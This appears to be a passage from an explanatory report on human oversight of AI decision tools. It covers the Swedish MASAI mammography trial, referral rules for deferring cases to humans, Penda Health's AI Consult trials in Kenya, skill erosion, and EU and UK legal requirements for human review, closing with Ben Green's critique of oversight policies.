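Laboratory experiments can show that reviewers miss planted errors, but not how a check affects patients when a clinic uses it in daily work. Researchers have measured the effects on patients for two designs. In Sweden, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram (a breast X-ray). In Kenya, AI checked a clinician's notes and interrupted only when it found a serious problem.

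### How MASAI divided the reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many countries are short of breast radiologists, who may look at hundreds of images a week, most of them normal.

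The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which mammograms were worth a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had to read the images once before turning on the marks. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman for further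 tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

At least one person still read every mammogram, so the software could not clear a woman by itself. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and they could discuss a difficult case with a colleague in a meeting.

In earlier studies of the same version, 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers were in mammograms with a score of 10. Suppose six in every 1,000 women have a cancer that screening can find, and 87% of those cancers are in the top-scoring tenth. That tenth would have about 52 cancers per 1,000 women, and the rest would have fewer than one. A second reading in the top tenth would therefore be about 60 times as likely to be of a woman with cancer as one in the rest.

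### Fewer readings and more cancers found

The table combines results from the full trial, as reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and *Augmentation or erosion*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
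| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lång and colleagues published a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. They are the trial's closest measure of residual error, because neither the software nor the radiologists caught them, although some are new tumours that no reader could have seen. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success in advance as the AI group having at most 20% more interval cancers than the other group. The researchers were willing to risk that increase in return for less reading by radiologists.

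MASAI passed that test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group than in the other group (82 versus 93). But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly calls the difference non-significant.

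The rise in sensitivity is firmer evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years, and finding them raises sensitivity whether or not it helps the patient. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, so finding them early is useful. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them exposes women to treatment they did not need.

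Lund University reports that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive (able to spread) but had not reached the lymph nodes. The European position paper takes this as a sign of real benefit. In the safety analysis, however, 60 of the 244 cancers in the AI group were still confined to the place where they began, compared with 38 of 203 in the other group. Such cancers are the most likely to be harmless. None of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

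The trial also tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Removing second readings cannot by itself increase the number of cancers found, so the gain must have come from the marks, the visible scores or the default recall of the top 1%. The routing accounted for most of the reduction in workload.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that MASAI used one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country. ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a different arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score then sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist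 had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' readings independent of the software but still requires two radiologists per mammogram. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload* (Pickover, 2026) reports on two further trials in Britain, one of which found that AI could raise detection by 10.4%.

### When to refer a case to a person

MASAI used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. A more ambitious system would decide the clear cases alone and refer only the doubtful ones to a human. An extension of the cost rule given earlier can determine which cases to refer.

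As before, p is the probability that a case is a true one, C_FN is the cost of missing it and C_FP is the cost of acting wrongly. Without a reviewer, the system takes the cheaper option, so its expected cost is the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP. A reviewer who is always right brings that cost down to zero but takes time, which costs C_R. Referral is worthwhile when

min(p × C_FN, (1 − p) × C_FP) > C_R

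Suppose a missed case counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 10 and a review as 1. If p is below 0.01, leaving the case alone has an expected loss of less than 1, so it is better than a review. If p is above 0.90, the same is true of acting at once. The system should refer everything in between. Because a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm, a case with a 5% probability needs a reviewer but one with a 95% probability does not.

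C. K. Chow worked out the basic form of this rule in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, and analysed it further in 1970. Engineers call the rule the reject option. The machine leaves a character unidentified when its best guess is not probable enough, and a person reads it instead.

### How the rule breaks down

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer misses a share m of true cases and wrongly acts on a share f of the others, the rule becomes

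min(p × C_FN, (1 − p) × C_FP) > C_R + p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × f × C_FP

With the same costs, a reviewer who misses 20% of true cases and wrongly acts on 10% of the others is worth consulting only when p is between about 2.5% and 28%. When p is 60%, acting at once has an expected cost of 4, while asking this reviewer first has an expected cost of 13.4, because the reviewer will dismiss one true case in five. If the reviewer is much less accurate than the rule assumes, sending every uncertain case to them can therefore do more harm than letting the software decide.

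The burden of each review also depends on how many cases are referred, because extra referrals take time from the others and can cause alert fatigue. A rule that looks best when cases are considered one at a time can therefore overload the reviewers.

The rule also works only if p is a true probability. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, 5% of the cases it scores at 5% turn out to be true ones. If cases scored at 0.5% are really true 2% of the time, the system will leave them unreviewed at an expected cost of 2 each, when a review would have cost 1. Since nobody looks at these cases, the organisation may never find out. MASAI's designers avoided this by having a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring mammograms and following the women for two years.

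Scores also become wrong when the base rate changes. If a developer calibrates a tool where 2% of patients have a disease, and a clinic uses it where 8% do, the correction given earlier turns a score of 0.8% into a probability of about 3.3%. The system would not flag that patient for review, although the clinic's own costs would justify one.

A software update can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, and a newer one gave 93.5% that score. The newer version did better, but a hospital that installs it and keeps MASAI's cut-off is no longer using the rule the trial tested.

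### Systems that learn when to defer

Chow's rule uses only the software's uncertainty, while a system that learns to defer also uses the reviewer's likely accuracy. Its developers train it on past cases for which they know the software's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. It uses these cases to estimate whether the software or the person is more likely to be right about a new case, and assigns the case accordingly, allowing for the time the person would spend on it.

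Suppose software is right about 90% of all mammograms, and a radiologist is right about 95% of those with little dense tissue but only 80% of those with a lot. The software may be equally unsure about both kinds, so Chow's rule would treat them alike. A system that had learned the radiologist's strengths would refer only the mammograms with little dense tissue to the radiologist.

This requires many cases that the person has judged without help, and it assumes that the person will keep working the same way. That assumption is doubtful because new staff have different strengths, and a radiologist who knows that the system sends only certain cases may start to read them differently. The system's estimates of both the reviewer and the patients can therefore become outdated.

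### AI Consult checks the clinician's work

AI Consult reverses the usual order, so the clinician decides and the software reviews the decision. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it for its clinical officers. Clinical officers do most of Kenya's primary care, after three years of training and a supervised year. One of Penda's officers, Vyonne Njeri, described a recent case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect.

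*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI Consult works. Each time a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert appears over the record, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

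Penda reached this design by trial and error. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The design Penda chose checks each part of the record as the clinician completes it, when the clinician has had time to form a view but can still revise it.

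The designers also had to decide which problems should interrupt clinicians. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history triggered too many alerts at first, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. The green tick was needed because without it clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was coming.

The laboratory evidence on forming a view first was mixed, but AI Consult differs from those experiments in how software errors affect care. If the software fails to flag a clinician's mistake, the clinician's decision stands, as it would have without the tool. A false alert can still mislead, but by then the clinician has examined the patient and written down a reason for doing something else.

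### The part that managers played

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A group of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had access to the tool.

| Errors in | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
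|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month differences in diagnosis and treatment are too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians had received some training by then, but 35% to 40% of their visits still ended with at least one red alert unresolved. The rate was similar for clinicians without the tool, whose notes the software checked without showing them alerts.

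Penda's managers then began to promote the tool. Experienced colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and teams discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved someone's care. Each clinician was also told how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

The study cannot separate the effect of the coaching from that of the software fixes, because all the clinicians with AI Consult got both. Engineers made the fixes during the first month. Before then, alerts had arrived slowly, and red ones had not always been visible.

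Ranking staff by how closely their work matches the software's output is risky, as the nH Predict case illustrates. A clinician can improve their ranking by following a bad alert or by rewording the notes until the red alert disappears. Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, and its clinicians could still refuse them. But the measure counts every refusal as a failure, even when the clinician was right.

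### How much of the improvement reached patients

The reductions are relative to a high error rate. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. Even when the last check on treatment was green, raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits.

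The raters saw only the written record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and their notes were about a fifth longer by the end, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two raters judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. Such disagreement would not favour either group, but it makes the absolute error rates uncertain.

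When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about six in ten patients had not answered. Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to good treatment. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than other patients to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had received what they wanted.

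Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but it did find cases in which a warning had failed to prevent harm. In the first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after AI Consult had repeatedly recommended oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the random assignment and blinded ratings are safeguards against bias, but both organisations stood to benefit from a positive result.

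### The later trial

A second trial was more independent of OpenAI. The company gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but the Gates Foundation paid for the research, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and looked for treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

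Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but doesn't mention that the AI group had slightly more failures before the adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. Still, the result is weak evidence of a benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment.

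The trial was too small to settle whether the tool lowers the failure rate. It was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and few tools could halve the rate in clinics that already work fairly well. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians did find better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group, which agrees with the first study. But the researchers found no difference in more concrete measures, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure started treatment. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

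The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was justified in only 28% of cases. Even if every refusal was unjustified, 484 of the 716 unjustified responses would still have come from clinicians who followed the advice fully or partly. Counting how many clinicians acted on an alert would therefore have missed most of the unjustified responses.

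Clinicians in this trial had no extra incentive to follow the tool, which may be why so many followed it only in part. The trial shows what to expect when an organisation switches on AI Consult and lets staff use it as they see fit. It did not test the more intensive coaching used in the first study, which might increase the benefit or lead clinicians to follow more bad alerts.

### Whether people keep their skills

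A check that works in its first months may weaken if the people doing it lose the ability to work without the software. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Quality is usually measured by the share of examinations that find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, this share fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards.

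The review *Augmentation or erosion* treats the result as a warning sign that needs confirming, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison. A change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 17% of others, and their skill never changes. If the share of high-risk patients drops from a half to a quarter, the detection rate drops from 28.5% to about 23%. Busier clinics could also lower the rate.

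If the loss is real, how much it matters depends on how often doctors work without the software. The same review describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If those gains and the six-point loss all applied at one hospital, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different hospitals. But a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone is also less able to catch the software's mistakes, and a hospital that counts only the total would not notice this change.

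MASAI provides little evidence on this because its radiologists kept reading some mammograms without AI. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so about half their sessions were unaided. That may have preserved their skills in a way that full-time use of AI would not. Alternating could also have biased the trial in AI's favor, because if working with AI made the radiologists worse at reading alone, the comparison group's results would have been worse too.

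Clinicians may have learned from AI Consult to avoid problems before it flagged them. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. However, the period was short and the software was still running. GPT-4o also rated the notes, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that it rates well.

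Penda could measure how well clinicians work alone after months with the tool by hiding the alerts during randomly chosen shifts while the software kept checking in the background, as it did for the comparison group in the first study. But clinicians on those shifts would not see warnings about their patients. In the first study, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see.

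## What European and British law requires of human oversight

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of some systems because of their purpose, and an organisation cannot avoid the Act's duties by adding a reviewer. EU data protection law, by contrast, restricts decisions that software makes alone, so a reviewer who genuinely takes part can take a decision outside that restriction. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It kept EU data protection law when it left the EU, but relaxed the rules on automated decisions in February 2026.

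### How its purpose makes a system high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside body's approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Others are intended for uses the Act lists in eight areas, including policing, border control, employment and essential public services. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

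The list is exhaustive, so a tool for choosing which humanities grants to cancel would probably not be on it, however much harm it did. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not avoid the list of high-risk uses by describing its product vaguely. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses, those uses would count as part of the system's intended purpose. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's sales examples promote the banned use.

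Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, if an employer uses a chatbot to score job applicants even though its maker has clearly ruled out hiring, the employer would probably have to assess the risks, test the accuracy and design the oversight itself. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on when Article 25 applies.

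### What providers and deployers must do

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess the risks of its intended use and of foreseeable misuse. The maker of a CV-scoring tool, for example, should expect busy recruiters to treat a low score as a rejection, even if the manual describes the score as advice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to address this kind of misuse too.

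The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a screen that shows the CV before the score, or specify others for the deployer to put in place. Either way, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely.

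Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Without these, an override button is of little use. Former naviHealth employees said that managers judged them by how closely patients' stays matched the tool's forecast. A deployer that judged its staff this way would find it hard to show that they had real authority to depart from the tool.

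Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is weak protection, because planted errors lowered the scores of even the physicians in Pakistan, who had been trained to judge an AI's answers. The article sets a higher standard by requiring that people can oversee the system "effectively". But it sets no minimum, such as the share of wrong outputs an overseer should catch, and leaves most of that detail to technical standards.

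### Two people to confirm a biometric match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing camera images with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

How much the second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 30% of lookalikes. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9% of lookalikes. If they make the same mistakes, both could accept as many as 30%, even though they worked separately. The second check also loses some correct matches. If each person independently confirms 90% of correct matches, both will confirm only 81%.

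The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception is not limited to emergencies, such as the search for a kidnapped child, where a government could reasonably defend it. A wrong match in these areas can get someone detained. Under a broad national exception, one officer could confirm a match like the one in Robert Dillon's case, although the rest of Article 14 would still apply.

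### Why adding a person does not remove the duties

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. Human oversight is a duty that applies because a tool is high-risk, so it is not a reason to classify the tool differently.

A narrow exemption covers tools on the list that do not materially influence decisions. A tool can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. It must still register the tool in an EU database, according to the law firm Cooley.

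"Preparatory" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers a tool that finds the relevant laws and internal guidelines for a benefits official, but not one that evaluates the particular claim or recommends an outcome, even if the official reads the whole file afterwards. Similarly, sorting school applications by year group is a procedural task, but labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" is not.

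The exemption for improving completed work is equally limited. The Commission says that a tool which proposes a substantially different solution is not merely improving the first one. A hiring tool that re-read recruiters' rejections and proposed other candidates would therefore remain high-risk. The same limit could exclude Penda's AI Consult, although it might seem to fit the exemption because it comments on a clinician's decisions.

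A system cannot qualify for an exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Almost any tool that scores job applicants is therefore ineligible. A provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting a tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

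The drawback of this strict approach is that a tool that makes cautious, easily checked suggestions gets the same classification as one that managers follow blindly. But a more lenient rule would reward providers for promising human review, and that promise would be easiest to make where reviewers simply click "approve".

The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the European Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission's page for the guidelines has only the draft of 19 May.

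### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. One reason was that technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service.

Even then, many systems already on the market will not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Cooley adds that a provider may keep selling a model if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline. An employer could therefore buy a CV-scoring tool in 2028 that is exempt from the oversight duties. Providers that often redesign their software will lose this exemption sooner.

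### When software decides alone

Until those dates, the main European rule on automated decisions in areas such as hiring is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

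European regulators have said since 2017 that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human gives it only a "token review". In their largest case on that article so far, they did not have to judge whether a review was token, because they found no human decision at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

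Article 22 is harder to apply when a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on a score. The Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. Someone who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

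The court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's decision counted. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In a second case, in February 2025, the court held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

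The court did not say how strong the influence must be. One way to measure it is to compare applicants who score just above and just below a lender's usual cut-off. Suppose the lender refuses 97% of applicants who score 49 and 10% of those who score 50. The two groups should be almost equally creditworthy, so the large gap in refusals suggests that the score determines the outcome. If staff weighed other evidence, the gap would be much smaller. This comparison is more informative than the rate at which staff agree with the score.

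### The British rules since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone, but only if they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

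The change makes it easier for an organisation to have a person review decisions only after they are made, and only when someone objects. Any mistakes about people who do not object then go uncorrected, as with the appeals over nursing-home care.

As in the EU, these rules do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in taking the decision. The ICO's draft guidance says the reviewer should be trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designer does not influence a particular person's result.

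In 2019 the ICO said that reviewers should be confident their employer would not penalise them for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. Under that approach, an organisation needs some record of how its reviewers reached their decisions, as well as their signatures.

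The new guidance is not yet final. The ICO consulted on its draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), from 31 March to 29 May and plans to publish the final version in winter 2026, according to its *Technology* page. Its online advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still describes the guidance as "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which Arnold & Porter does not expect to take effect until 2027 (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

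### What the regulator found among employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily told the ICO how they used automation in hiring. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* presents the results. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most of the employers thought their tools were decision support, but the evidence showed that they were using them to make solely automated decisions. As a result, they had not put the required safeguards in place.

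Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* suggests that employers mistakenly assume they comply with the law because a recruiter looks at the shortlist. The recruiter reviews only the candidates the software selected, so if nobody looks at the others, the software alone has rejected them.

The findings cannot show how common the problem is across Britain, because the employers were volunteers, not a random sample. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average. But the ICO looked mainly at major employers and recruitment platforms, which probably use more automation than most businesses.

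The findings cast doubt on official statistics about automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, says only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported making such decisions in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that people remain involved. If other businesses mislabel their tools as these employers did, the true figure is higher. The same document reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, but that figure does not show whether the checks ever change a result.

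The ICO also found good practice. Some employers showed hiring managers only the relevant information about a candidate, and some offered telephone interviews to disabled people who could not use an automated assessment. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the end of March.

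### One round of hiring under both systems

A hypothetical company has offices in Dublin and London. Each office receives 1,000 applications and scores the CVs with the same software. A recruiter interviews people from the top 100. The table shows how the law would treat three ways of handling the other 900, assuming that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply to the software.

| What happens to the 900 | AI Act, Dublin | GDPR, Dublin | UK rules, London |
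|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects them | High-risk | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| A recruiter confirms the rejections in bulk | High-risk | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| A recruiter reads and judges every application | High-risk | Normally outside Article 22 | Outside the rules on automated decisions |

In Dublin, the company might rely on the exception for contracts. European regulators accept in their guidelines that automatic sifting may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but that argument is weaker for 1,000 applications.

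Confirming 900 rejections at four seconds each takes an hour, while reading 900 applications for five minutes each takes 75 hours. As a compromise, the company might have the recruiter read only the 100 applications closest to the cut-off, which takes about eight hours. The rules on automated decisions would then probably not apply to those 100 decisions, but software alone would still have rejected the other 800 people.

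Under the SCHUFA ruling, a separate firm that supplies scores to a recruiter may itself be making an automated decision if the recruiter draws strongly on them, even if the recruiter reads every CV. British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

Suppose the software gives a London applicant a low score because it treats the four years she spent caring for a parent as missing experience. If it rejects her automatically, the company must tell her that the decision was automated and let her ask for a person with real authority to review it. She loses those safeguards if a recruiter reads her CV and rejects her for the same reason. That is reasonable if the recruiter really considered her case, but she cannot easily find out whether that happened.

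In Dublin, the AI Act would give her some protection in both situations. The company would have to tell her that it was using a high-risk system, and she could ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision if she thought it had harmed her fundamental rights. The provider would also have had to look for such errors before selling the software. But the Act does not give her a right to have a person reconsider her application.

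If the company instead used software that only put the CVs into a standard format, the software could be exempt from the high-risk category because it would perform a narrow procedural task. The recruiter would then have to read all 1,000 CVs or find another way to decide which to read.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Some critics doubt that better-drafted oversight duties would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give governments a false sense of security about adopting flawed or controversial tools. They also let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for mistakes, because the blame can fall on the person who was supposed to catch them.

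Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool. For example, a police force that wanted face-search software would have to show that its officers could reject lookalikes in blurred images, and a policy describing the results as "investigative leads" would not be enough.

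The evidence for Green's first claim is strong but not uniform. Doctors followed bad advice about heart sounds, and reviewers in the Commission's hiring experiment passed on a biased tool's preferences. But the cardiologists who worked with AMIE usually identified its mistakes, so oversight can work when reviewers have the right knowledge and something to check the tool's output against. Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because that would require knowing which tools governments would have rejected if nobody had offered human review as a safeguard.

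A defender of the AI Act could reply that the Act also requires the system itself to be sound. Providers must meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after they have done so. This answers part of Green's objection, provided that regulators enforce the other requirements. It does not help if people cannot detect the remaining risks.

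Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. A person can also give reasons, take responsibility, or treat somebody with dignity by listening to them. A benefits official might be worth having for those purposes even if they never improved on the software's accuracy. But the law should then specify which job the official has, so that an official who is there to listen isn't counted as a check on the software's mistakes.

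In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux agrees with Green that overseers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. He recommends designing oversight as democracies design their institutions, on the assumption that officials will sometimes fail. Overseers might have to justify their decisions, make them jointly with others and hold the role for a limited period. Overseers who decide jointly could still all make the same mistake.

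Green's proposal concerns governments, so it would not cover most private employers and insurers. A public vote may also give little protection to a minority that bears most of a tool's errors. His demand for evidence is easier to extend, because a law could require an insurer or employer to show that its reviewers catch mistakes before it relies on their review.

The AI Act requires only part of what Green proposes. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe their plans for human oversight and notify a regulator of the assessment's results, but they do not have to show that the oversight works or get the public's approval.

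## How a control point is specified and tested

To show that a human check works, as Green demands, an organisation first has to describe it in enough detail to test. "A human makes the final decision" is too vague because it leaves out what the person sees, how long they have and what happens if they disagree.

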